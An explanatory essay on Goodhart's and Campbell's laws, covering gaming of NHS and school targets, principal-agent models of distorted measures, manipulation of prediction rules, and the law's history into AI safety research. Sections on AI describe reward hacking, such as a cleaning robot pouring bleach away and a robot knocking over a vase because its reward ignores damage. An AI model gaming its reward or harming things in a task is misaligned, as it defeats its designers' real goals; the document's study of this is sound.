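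According to this estimate, the target shortened waits by 19 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital. The additional patients used few hospital resources, which suggests that doctors admitted them mainly to meet the target. Even so, government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. Shorter waits are a more likely reason than the extra admissions, because the effect on deaths varied across patient groups with how much their waits had fallen, but not with how much their chances of admission had risen.

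The estimate assumes that staff did not choose healthier patients to hurry through before the deadline. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing patients' recorded characteristics and found no difference, but doctors can see signs of illness that are not recorded. If the assumption holds, the target saved lives even though it distorted medical decisions in much the way Campbell would have predicted.

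### Why some targets work better than others

A target is safer when meeting it is a large part of the true goal or helps achieve that goal. A patient who leaves the emergency department sooner may benefit even if the staff cared only about the target, whereas a unit that finds more bodies to count has not necessarily brought the end of a war closer. Bevan and Hood make a similar point about targets that cover only part of an organisation's work, as with the eye appointments. The next part explains how economists have modelled the way people divide their effort between rewarded and unrewarded tasks.

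People are also more likely to cheat when cheating is easier than doing better work. In Chicago, teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classrooms that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to alter two tests with different correct answers. Benaine and Kroll (2018) argue in *Explaining Effort Substitution in Performance Systems* that public organisations are more likely to neglect unrewarded work when their tasks are difficult, and less likely when they have a strong sense of mission.

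Greener's *Performance management that works?* (2017) compares two English programmes with reputations for success and likewise emphasises people's own motivation to do the job well. But a target can weaken that motivation. Bevan and Hood warn that managers who report honestly may see others get better ratings by gaming and learn to do the same. An early period of honest reporting is therefore weak evidence that later reporting will be honest.

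Weisbrod (2025), in *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don't Work*, argues that gaming undermines well-intentioned financial incentives in many public programmes. The four-hour target fits this view poorly, since it came with heavy fines and still seems to have helped patients. Strong incentives make cheating more tempting, as they did in Chicago's weaker classrooms, but they can also push people to make real improvements where these are possible. Apart from the Chicago comparisons, the evidence for this explanation comes from a few programmes that differed in many ways, and nobody has varied the conditions one at a time.

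### Audits and multiple indicators

Campbell recommended studying how people had discovered corruption in the past and building similar safeguards into institutions. An outside evaluator had exposed the contractors in Texarkana, and the teachers' union in Seattle had monitored a similar programme. He also wanted researchers to evaluate only policies and to refuse to evaluate individual administrators, pupils or welfare recipients, partly for the practical reason that people whose careers depend on an evaluation have the motive and the means to sabotage it. If the people running or using a programme contradicted the figures, he thought researchers should distrust the figures until they understood why.

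Chicago's retests show that a well-targeted audit can find cheating, but it is less clear whether audits deter it. The city began auditing test scores in 1996, at first mostly at random, but Jacob and Levitt found no significant effect on cheating in their incomplete data. They knew of only two cases in which the authorities had disciplined a teacher for cheating, so teachers had little to fear even if an audit caught them. As a simpler precaution, Jacob and Levitt suggest having an outside agency or teachers from another school give the tests.

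For the NHS, Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of the data and some uncertainty about what inspectors will check. They compare this uncertainty to speed cameras, where drivers may know the location of each camera but not whether it is switched on. They also favour random visits in person, partly because employees tip off inspectors. Nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely complete a visit without a useful tip-off. They expect these measures to reduce gaming but not to end it.

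Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway, writing about performance measures in 1956, doubted it. The evidence partly supports Ridgway. Star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, and organisations still gamed them, although a few key targets mattered much more than the rest. Chicago had one reading test and three mathematics tests, but a classroom was about ten times as likely to cheat on a given test if it cheated on exactly one of the others as if it cheated on none of them. Adding measures is of limited use if the same people can manipulate all of them. The patient surveys were more informative because patients, not hospital managers, supplied the answers.

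Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes the same point about schools. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's result, science and art count for nothing, and the school is under pressure to drop them. Testing more subjects reduces that pressure, but it takes up more teaching time and does nothing to stop pupils from cheating on tests.

Manheim discusses several other remedies and finds drawbacks in all of them, reasoning from examples more than from trials. Keeping a formula secret makes it harder to game, but over time people can work it out from who gets rewarded. Choosing the weights afterwards, or at random, also makes gaming harder, but people may think the result unfair, and those who choose afterwards can favour their friends. Rewarding people for reaching an acceptable standard instead of the highest possible score reduces the pressure to push a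 measure too far, but it can make them complacent once they reach the standard. A limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, for example, airlines tried to schedule them as close to the cap as possible.

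## Economic models of why people game a measure

Any remedy for gaming depends on a guess about how people will respond to it. Economists make that guess explicit by writing down what the measured person wants, what they give up by taking each action, and what the measure records, then working out what the person will do. The field is called principal-agent theory, after the principal, who wants work done, and the agent, who does it. In most examples, the principal is an employer and the agent is a worker.

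The classic model has only one kind of effort. The employer sees the worker's output, which also depends on luck, so the main drawback of a bonus is that it makes the worker's pay risky. Output stands for everything the employer cares about, so the worker can choose how hard to work but cannot work on the wrong thing. In 1975, the year of Goodhart's remark, Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admits with embarrassment that the classic model cannot represent the problem in Kerr's title.

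### One worker, two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher can spend time on basic skills, which the tests measure, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't.

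In the simplest version of the model, the teacher cares about the total time worked but not how it is divided among tasks. The teacher is happy to work up to some limit, say 40 hours a week, and wants extra pay only for going beyond it. Under a fixed wage, the teacher works 40 hours and the school can decide how to divide them.

Now the school adds a small bonus for test scores. Only time spent on basic skills earns the bonus, and teaching creative thinking is just as tiring, so the teacher works slightly more than 40 hours and spends all of them on basic skills. The best bonus is therefore zero if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful the builder is. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risky pay.

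The switch is this abrupt only because one hour substitutes perfectly for another. In a more general version, the teacher does some of both tasks even without a bonus, and each extra hour on the measured task displaces a fraction d of an hour on the other. If the measure is exact, the best bonus per hour of measured work is

B₁ − d × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of an extra hour on the measured and the unmeasured task. Suppose these are £30 and £40. If the tasks don't compete, d is zero and the best bonus is £30. If each hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus is £10, and if it displaces three quarters of an hour, the best bonus is nothing. Above that the formula gives a negative number, so the school would do better to penalize high scores. But d can also be negative. If pupils with good basic skills are easier to teach to think,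 the school should pay more than £30.

An employer can also change the job instead of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer the first worker stronger incentives. Restricting what workers may do on the side has a similar effect to a bonus, because they have fewer other ways to spend their time. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, adds that a firm can hire managers who already care more than the firm does about whatever it measures badly. It can then offer strong bonuses for what it measures well, with little risk that the managers will neglect the rest.

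Some patterns fit the theory. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to franchisees owning the long-term value of the business, which gives them a reason not to neglect it. Among electronics firms, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents was how hard it found individual sales to measure. But neither pattern shows workers moving effort from one task to another, and other theories may also explain them.

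Strong bonuses should work well where a job has few unmeasured parts. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a windscreen-fitting firm that switched from salaries to pay per windscreen. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted and kept faster workers.

### Baker's model of a distorted measure

A measure can also reward effort that is worth nothing. Until 1992, Sears paid mechanics in its American car-repair shops based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs. The economist George Baker used a model that covers both this problem and the neglect of unmeasured tasks. In *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, Gibbons and Kaplan (2015) credit the model's basic equations to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie.

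The worker chooses an amount of effort for each of two tasks, e = (e₁, e₂). Leaving out luck,

true value = f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂

measure = g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂

cost of effort to the worker = ½|e|² = ½(e₁² + e₂²).

f is how much a unit of each kind of effort adds to the employer's true goal, and g is how much it adds to the measure. The employer pays a salary plus b times the measure. An extra unit of effort on the first task earns the worker bg₁ and costs e₁, so the worker stops at e₁ = bg₁. Likewise, e₂ = bg₂. Raising b makes the worker put more effort into every task that raises the measure, but always in the proportions set by g.

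Pay only moves money from the employer to the worker, so their joint surplus is the true value minus the cost of effort:

S(b) = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².

The slope of this curve is f·g − b|g|². Setting it to zero gives the best bonus rate,

b* = f·g / |g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. At that rate the surplus is ½(f·g)²/|g|², which equals ½|f|² cos²θ. If the employer could pay for true value directly, the worker would choose e = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². The measure therefore attains a share cos²θ of the ideal surplus, as Budde (2006) shows in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*. At 30° the share is 75%, at 45° it is 50%, and at 90° it is zero.

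Suppose a mechanic's first task is making useful repairs and the second is selling unnecessary ones. Let f = (1, 0) and g = (0.5, 0.87). Both arrows have length 1 and the angle between them is 60°, so b* is 0.5. The ideal surplus is also 0.5.

| Bonus rate b | Useful effort | Wasted effort | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.217 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
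| 0.5 (b*) | 0.250 | 0.433 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 (2b*) | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1.5 (3b*) | 0.750 | 1.299 | 0.750 | 1.125 | −0.375 |

The best bonus achieves only 25% of the ideal surplus. For any angle below 90°, the surplus falls to zero at twice the best rate and is negative above that. This is because S(b) equals b(f·g − ½b|g|²), and the bracket turns negative once b exceeds 2f·g/|g|², which is 2b*.

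The true value keeps rising down the table, but the surplus falls because the cost of effort rises faster. The employer bears that cost, since nobody would take the job unless the pay covered it. A bonus reduces the true value only if the angle is greater than 90°. If each unnecessary repair did as much harm to the firm as a useful one did good, f would be (1, −1), and any bonus on this measure would make things worse.

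The formula for b* also distinguishes two faults in a measure. If the measure is too easy to raise, g is long and the employer can correct for it by lowering the bonus rate, but no rate can correct for a g that points in the wrong direction.

Gibbons uses the model to show why correlation is a poor test of a measure. A division's earnings and its company's share price may move together because both follow the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so paying managers for earnings gives them no reason to invest for the long run. A better test is how the manager's actions affect each quantity, and those effects can be very different even when the two are highly correlated in past data.

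The cos² rule assumes that the tasks are equally hard for the worker and don't affect each other. Budde gives an example with an angle of 45° in which each task makes the other easier. The rule would give a share of 50%, but the true share is 75%, because the worker tends to balance the two tasks under any bonus. In general, the relevant angle is between the effort the employer wants and the effort the measure produces. To calculate it, the employer needs to know how hard each task is for the worker and how the tasks affect each other, as well as f and g, and in practice may know none of these.

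### When people manipulate the inputs to a prediction

Lenders, insurers and others use prediction rules fitted to past data, and the people they assess have a reason to change their own data. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model this problem in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, published nearly half a century after Goodhart's remark in Sydney. They assume that a statistician fits a rule to honest data and publishes it. Later applicants alter their inputs to get a higher prediction, although this does not change the outcome the statistician wants to predict.

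Suppose the rule multiplies an input by β, and changing that input by an amount a costs the applicant ½ca². The change raises the prediction by βa, so the applicant chooses a = β/c. The prediction then rises by β²/c, which is twice the applicant's cost. With several inputs, the total error, which Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias, is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by c. If a rule has two inputs with coefficients 3 and 1, and c is 2, every prediction is 5 points too high.

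Statisticians often use ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, to stop a rule from fitting accidents in the data. The same penalty reduces Goodhart bias. But cross-validation, the usual way of checking a rule, does not detect the bias, because it tests the rule on a held-out part of the original data, and nobody had manipulated any of that data.

Hennessy and Goodhart recommend that the designer predict the manipulation and correct for it:

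1. Choose a set of candidate coefficients.
2. Work out how each person in the old data would have altered their inputs if they had faced that rule, and alter the data accordingly.
3. Keep the coefficients that give the best predictions from the altered data.

The right correction depends on how the cost of manipulation varies. In the example above, everyone shifts their inputs by the same amount, so the designer can keep the coefficients and subtract 5 points from every prediction. If the cost depends on the percentage change instead, people with larger true values manipulate more, and the designer has to reduce the coefficients. With c = 2, for instance, a coefficient of 4 should become 2. Applicants then report double their true value, so the prediction is correct.

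The corrected rule predicts as well as the original did on unmanipulated data, but the manipulation continues. In the first example, it still leaves each applicant worse off by the equivalent of 2.5 points, because anyone who stopped would get a score 5 points too low. A designer who cares about this loss should choose smaller coefficients than accuracy alone would require. Averaging two different rules also reduces the loss, and halves it if the rules are equally open to manipulation and have no inputs in common.

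This is closer to the Lucas critique than to Goodhart's original remark, since the old relationship changes in a way the designer can calculate. To do so, the designer must know the costs of manipulation, and the simple corrections work only if everyone faces the same costs. Suppose half the applicants can manipulate an input with coefficient 3 at c = 1 and the other half can't manipulate it at all. The first group's predictions rise by 9 points. Subtracting the average of 4.5 leaves the first group's predictions 4.5 points too high and the second group's 4.5 points too low, and the designer can't tell from the inputs who belongs to which group. Ball (2019), in *Incentive-Compatible Prediction*, finds that the best rule in such cases gives less weight to the inputs where gaming varies most from person to person.

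### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

The designer of an AI system often can't list everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this designer to someone drafting a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Such contracts are rarely possible, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. A reward function in reinforcement learning likewise assigns a value to every action in every state, and its designer has similar problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

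They apply the two-task model to self-driving cars. It is fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. A strong reward for arriving quickly may therefore make the car less cooperative, so designers may do better to use a weaker reward or none.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls this work mostly a conceptual framework and treats the language model as the agent. The mathematics partly carries over. Baker's worker maximizes the bonus minus the cost of effort, and standard language model training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence. Lowering β is like raising the bonus. With a very large β, the model stays at its reference policy, much as a worker on a fixed wage does the job as they would have anyway.

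But the KL penalty is a setting that developers choose, and nobody bears it as a cost. The loss in Baker's table comes entirely from the cost of effort, so it has no direct equivalent in training. Baker's model also can't explain a true reward that rises and then falls as the pressure increases, because true value in the model is always proportional to b. To explain that pattern, the relationship between the measure and the goal would have to change as the pressure increases.

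The comparison with employees also leaves out the law and custom that fill gaps in human contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function has no penalty for breaking vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it, because the employer could charge them for the damage or dismiss them. They would probably also feel bad about breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way of drawing on law and custom too. A fixed list of rules would not be enough, since breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies.

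Language models have learned a great deal about such norms from human text, which gives them an advantage over the robot. But a model that knows a norm may still have no reason to follow it. If going around the vase takes time and the reward counts only boxes, training will favour knocking the vase over.

Employees have their own aims before they are hired, which is why employers have to pay them. An AI system gets its aims from its designers, so in principle there is no conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict arises as soon as the reward differs from what the designers want, because the system then pursues its reward even at the designers' expense.

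Language models that have already been trained are more like employees in this respect. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson in which models shopped online for people with competing interests, and a model's earlier alignment training could override what its immediate user wanted. This suggests a version of Chaigneau's remedy, in which developers train a model to care about whatever later rewards will measure badly. But an employer can look for people who already have the right preferences, while developers have to instil them through training, which also relies on proxies.

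## Strathern's paraphrase and the law's arrival in AI research

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by Strathern, an anthropologist. She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting, and credited him. Hoskin's 1996 book chapter, "The 'awful idea of accountability'", stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's fifteen references include Hoskin's chapter but nothing by Goodhart.

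### Accountability and university audit

Hoskin thought people were coming to see the law as inescapable. In his view, the law follows from accountability, the practice of making people answer for their performance against a written, numerical record. Such a record blurs the difference between what is and what ought to be. A department's average mark of 62 is at first a fact about last year's students. Once the university expects 62, the number is also a standard, and staff have a reason to care about the number itself.

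Strathern traced the practice to Cambridge, which began rating students by written and oral examinations in the mid-1700s. In 1792 someone proposed giving every answer a numerical mark so that examiners could rank the candidates and declare the best Number One. Anyone could inspect the written results later, and once people could measure performance, they could also set targets for it. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces long extracts from Strathern's account.

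Two centuries later, official assessors were examining the universities. The Teaching Quality Assessment assessed how each department organised its teaching rather than what its students knew. The Research Assessment Exercise rated research, but it also gave credit for a good "research culture". Strathern compared this to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils to the exam. She feared that auditing on this scale would damage the academic life it was supposed to check.

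That complaint is different from the one in her famous sentence, which is about a good measure that got worse. Teaching procedures are only loosely connected to learning, so they would be a weak proxy even if no university tried to score well on them.

Her example of such a measure is the upper second, or 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. She argued that the more people expect students to get a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one student from another. If 30% of graduates get at least a 2.1, an employer who requires one is choosing from the top 30%. If 80% do, the same requirement excludes only the bottom 20%. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the students may even have learned more. The 2.1 would then be worse for ranking graduates but might still be a fair sign that they had reached a certain standard, so whether it has failed depends on what the employer wanted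 it for.

### What the new wording changed

Goodhart described a statistical regularity between two quantities, such as money and income, that comes under pressure for control purposes. Hoskin and Strathern kept only one of the quantities, so readers have to work out what the measure was good for. They also extended the law from economic control to any target and dropped Goodhart's "tend to". Strathern's famous sentence doesn't treat the damage as a matter of degree, though her next sentence, about the 2.1, does.

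An objection from the economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Unintended Consequences, helps show why the difference matters. Smith thinks Goodhart's own wording is obviously false. In his example, populations that washed their hands more had less infectious disease, and the correlation survived after governments promoted hand-washing. Goodhart claimed only a tendency, so one counterexample doesn't refute him. But the example shows that a regularity can withstand a lot of pressure if one quantity causes the other and people have no easy way to fake it.

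Strathern's version is more useful for cases of faking. If inspectors scored restaurants by the signatures on a hand-washing log, staff could sign the log without washing their hands. The log would become a bad measure of hand-washing, even though washing would prevent as much disease as before.

Campbell and Lucas made different claims again:

| Statement | What fails | What causes it | Must anyone be gaming? |
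|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart, 1975 | A statistical regularity | Pressure on it for control purposes | No |
| Campbell, 1976 | An indicator, and the social process it monitors | Use of the indicator in social decisions | Usually |
| Lucas, 1976 | An equation fitted to past behaviour | A change in policy, to which people adapt | No |
| Strathern, 1997 | A measure | Making it a target | No |

Only Campbell mentioned corruption, so Manheim and Garrabrant treat his law as closest to adversarial Goodhart, the variant in which an agent with other aims exploits the measure. They also point out that nobody had stated Goodhart's, Campbell's or Lucas's ideas formally, and that later writers applied them well beyond their original subjects.

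The applied mathematician McIntyre (2000), who was careful to say that Strathern was following Hoskin, stretched Goodhart's law too far when he called it a sociological analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. Measurement alone is not the cause of the problem in any of the four statements. Campbell, for example, trusted Chicago's census figures because hardly anyone had used them for political decisions.

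### Who was first?

Campbell has the better claim to the general idea. In his 1969 paper on reforms as experiments, he warned that "politically motivated changes in record keeping" would follow once people used official records as social indicators. He gave the example of Orlando Wilson's reorganisation of the Chicago police, after which reported petty thefts rose sharply because Wilson had also reformed the bookkeeping, while reported homicides barely changed. Campbell concluded that some measures are more susceptible to changes in record keeping than others.

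Campbell also anticipated Strathern in the 1969 paper. He expected indicators to replace the problems they imperfectly indicate as "the goal of social action", and governments to legislate to change the indicator. For example, the divorce rate shifted sharply when Germany changed its divorce law in 1900. Campbell saw no reason to think that marriages had become happier or more stable. The law had only made the divorce rate a worse indicator of marital trouble, without anyone falsifying a record. This is why the table says "usually" for Campbell.

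Other researchers were already using the warning before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. The 1974 article *Getting the Crime Rate Down* quotes it to support the argument that the FBI's crime statistics are inadequate and influenced by how people use them.

Campbell (1991) explained in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, which he had drafted in 1971, that officials would fear evaluation because the data that show whether a programme works can also show whether its administrators are effective. In May 1974, the year before Goodhart's talk, Campbell presented a version of his paper on planned social change at a conference in Hungary, though that version may not have contained the sentence now known as Campbell's law.

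Jeffery Rodamar, of the US Department of Education, argued in a 2018 article, "There ought to be a law!", that Campbell came first. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the article and agree that Campbell arguably did.

Both men had predecessors of a sort. Jerome Ravetz's 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* discusses how people doing complex or subtle work can pursue their own goals at the expense of the task, but Ravetz did not state this as a law about measures. V. F. Ridgway had criticised performance measures in 1956, and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had set out the logic of the Lucas critique in 1938.

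Separating the claims resolves much of the dispute. Goodhart's point about regularities in monetary data isn't in Campbell's work, but the sentence that made Goodhart's name famous outside economics is closer to what Campbell wrote in 1969 than to what Goodhart said in 1975.

### Wiener, Amodei and Garrabrant

AI researchers had a similar worry that predates both laws. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in 1960. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want, and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

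Wiener's warning resembles Goodhart's law, but the two arose separately. Wiener wrote fifteen years earlier, about purposes rather than statistics. Goodhart's law concerns a relationship that held until someone relied on it, whereas Wiener's warning applies even if the purpose given to the machine never accurately described what its makers wanted.

In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues brought the law into AI safety by name in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how machine learning systems might cause accidents. They list Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking. In their example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so the designer rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then earn the reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

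Amodei and colleagues explain that the correlation between the reward and the task breaks down when a system optimizes the reward strongly. This is close to Goodhart's idea, and they usefully add that the strength of the pressure matters. They credit the law to economics, but their wording is nearly Strathern's, with "metric" in place of "measure".

In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant quoted Goodhart's original wording in a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He argued that Goodhart's sentence covers at least four different mechanisms, which the next part describes. Manheim and Garrabrant's later paper on these mechanisms cites seven works, including Goodhart, Campbell and Rodamar but not Strathern, Wiener or "Concrete Problems". So Strathern's wording helped to bring the law into AI research, but it was not the only route.

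The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked two economic quantities that officials could observe. Garrabrant replaced one of them with the true goal, which may be unobservable, and replaced "control" with optimization. Optimization includes merely selecting among things that already exist, so the new version covers many cases that Goodhart's did not.

Garrabrant thought the adversarial mechanism was the main one behind the original law. Manheim, who had written about the law in 2016, replied that it was the only one of the four that Goodhart may have intended. The British record offers limited support for this adversarial reading, because the round-tripping companies were not trying to manipulate M3 and most of the evasion of the corset came after Goodhart's remark.

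### Strathern's wording in later AI papers

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, state Goodhart's law in Strathern's words and cite both Strathern and Goodhart. They note that Goodhart's encyclopedia entry refers to her phrasing. They think the law matters especially for AI because training a deep learning model means adjusting it to minimize a numerical loss, so a measure is the target by definition.

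Taken literally, Strathern's sentence would make every training loss a bad measure, which is clearly wrong. Developers routinely test a model on data left out of training, and for much of training its results on that data improve as the training loss falls. Developers need to know how far they can reduce the loss before those results stop improving, but Strathern's sentence doesn't cover degree.

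The word "target" also affects how people tell the history. Thomas and Uminsky write that central banks targeted measures that had a stable relationship to inflation, and that the relationships then broke down. The British dates don't fit that order, but Goodhart's entry also calls the measures targets, so the mistake, if it is one, may have come from him.

This literature mostly omits Hoskin. Neither "Concrete Problems" nor Thomas and Uminsky's retelling of the law's origins mentions him, and Unintended Consequences quotes the passage on examinations without the sentence in which Strathern credits him.

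A more recent example is Landgrebe and Smith's essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They cite Goodhart for the observation about monetary policy and Strathern for its "familiar form", then restore the idea of correlation, which her version leaves out. They write that a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it is supposed to detect, and that optimizing for the benchmark weakens that correlation. As they acknowledge, a compromised benchmark doesn't show that the ability is absent.

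They still attribute too much to the law. One of their cases is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tests would have been bad measures even if nobody had aimed for a high score.

OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. This fits Strathern's sentence better, because a score means less once a model has seen the answers. But the problems and solutions were public, and a developer who trains on large amounts of public code can include them by accident. The benchmark would then become a worse measure, as Strathern's sentence predicts, but not because anyone had made it a target.

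## Four ways a proxy can fail

Garrabrant's claim that Goodhart's sentence covers at least four mechanisms matters in practice because they call for different remedies. Suppose a software company wants to hire one programmer and gives 1,000 applicants the same test. The true goal is to hire the person who would do the job best, and the proxy is the test score. The score could let the company down in four ways:

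- The highest scorer was probably lucky as well as good (regressional Goodhart).
- Very high scores may mean something different from ordinary scores (extremal Goodhart).
- The company may raise its own programmers' scores in ways that don't improve their work (causal Goodhart).
- Applicants may get hold of the questions (adversarial Goodhart).

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote down simple models of these failures and divided three of them further. They point out that several often occur together.

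### Regressional Goodhart

Anyone who selects for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the score is the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If a test is used to choose among applicants, for example, an applicant can get a high score by being good, lucky or both, so those with the highest scores tend to be both.

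To work out how far the company should discount a score, suppose that G also follows a bell curve, that G and E both average zero, and that they are independent. Their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) are σ_G² and σ_E². We want the fraction b of the score that predicts G best, which means that the part left over, G − bM, should have no correlation with M. The covariance of G with M is σ_G², because the error is unrelated to G, and the variance of M is σ_G² + σ_E². The leftover part is therefore uncorrelated with M when

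σ_G² − b(σ_G² + σ_E²) = 0,

and so

expected G, given a score of m = m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²).

With bell curves, a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, so it averages zero at every score. The formula therefore holds for extreme scores as well as ordinary ones.

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Half of any score is then skill and half is luck, on average.

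Let G and E both have a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 4.6 and the winner's expected true value is about 2.3. If the company could choose on the true values instead, it would get about 3.2.

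| Applicants | Winner's score | Winner's expected true value | True value if choosing on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More applicants always help. However many there are, the winner is worth half their score, which is about 71% of what the company would have got if it had chosen applicants by the goal itself.

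With 1,000 applicants, a company that took the winning score at face value would expect 4.6 and get 2.3. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even though the test is unbiased, meaning that one person's scores on many equivalent tests would average out to their true value. The company chose this score because it was the highest of 1,000, so it probably includes a large positive error. If all the applicants were equally good, the winning score would be about 3.2 too high.

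Bayes' rule corrects the estimate by combining the score with what the company knows about applicants in general, which here means halving every score. The estimate for the winner falls from 4.6 to 2.3, which is right on average. But the applicants stay in the same order, so the company hires the same person and still gets 2.3 instead of 3.2. It can't recover the other 0.9 by calculation, because the test doesn't contain the information.

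The correction can improve the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one applicant scores 4 on a short test with an error variance of 3, and another scores 3 on a longer test with an error variance of 0.5. The corrected estimates are 4 × 1/4 = 1 and 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the company should hire the applicant with the lower score.

Garrabrant suggests choosing with one proxy, then using a second with independent errors to estimate the true value of the choice. If the winner takes another test, the new score will average 2.3, and the company doesn't need to know either variance. Machine learning developers do much the same when they check a model on data left out of training. If all 1,000 applicants take both tests and the company chooses the one with the highest average score, the errors partly cancel and the winner's expected true value rises to about 2.6.

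Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign of the four, because the highest scorer is still the best choice. But if the measure's errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scorer may be hardly better than the average applicant, as the next part explains.

### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The company presumably trusts its test because its current staff's scores correlate with the quality of their work. But the top scorer among 1,000 applicants may score far higher than anyone on the staff, and the correlation may not hold at that level.

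One possible cause is a model that was too simple from the start. Suppose the staff all scored between 30 and 50 out of 100, with an average of 40. Let s be the number of points above 40, divided by ten. The company fits a straight line and predicts that a person's value is s, when it is really s − 0.15s². (Perhaps people who are extremely fast at short puzzles tend to be impatient with long projects.)

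| Test score | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 70 | 3 | 1.65 |
| 90 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.60 |

In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the proxy is the goal plus a neglected term, here 0.15s². This term is at most 0.15 among the present staff, so ordinary variation between people could easily hide it. The best score to hire at is about 73. Above that, stronger selection gets the company a worse programmer, even though the company predicts a better one.

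The other possible cause is a change of regime. The company may have learned the correct relationship for ordinary scores, but a different one holds above some cutoff a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

Suppose nearly everyone who scores above 90 solves programming puzzles as a hobby, and such a score is worth only as much as one 20 points lower. Then a is 90, x is 0 and y is −20. These applicants took up the hobby for its own sake, not to game the test. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for.

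Collecting more data on the current staff or fitting a more flexible curve could in principle reveal the neglected term in the table, but neither could reveal a change of regime at 90 points, because nobody on the staff has scored close to that.

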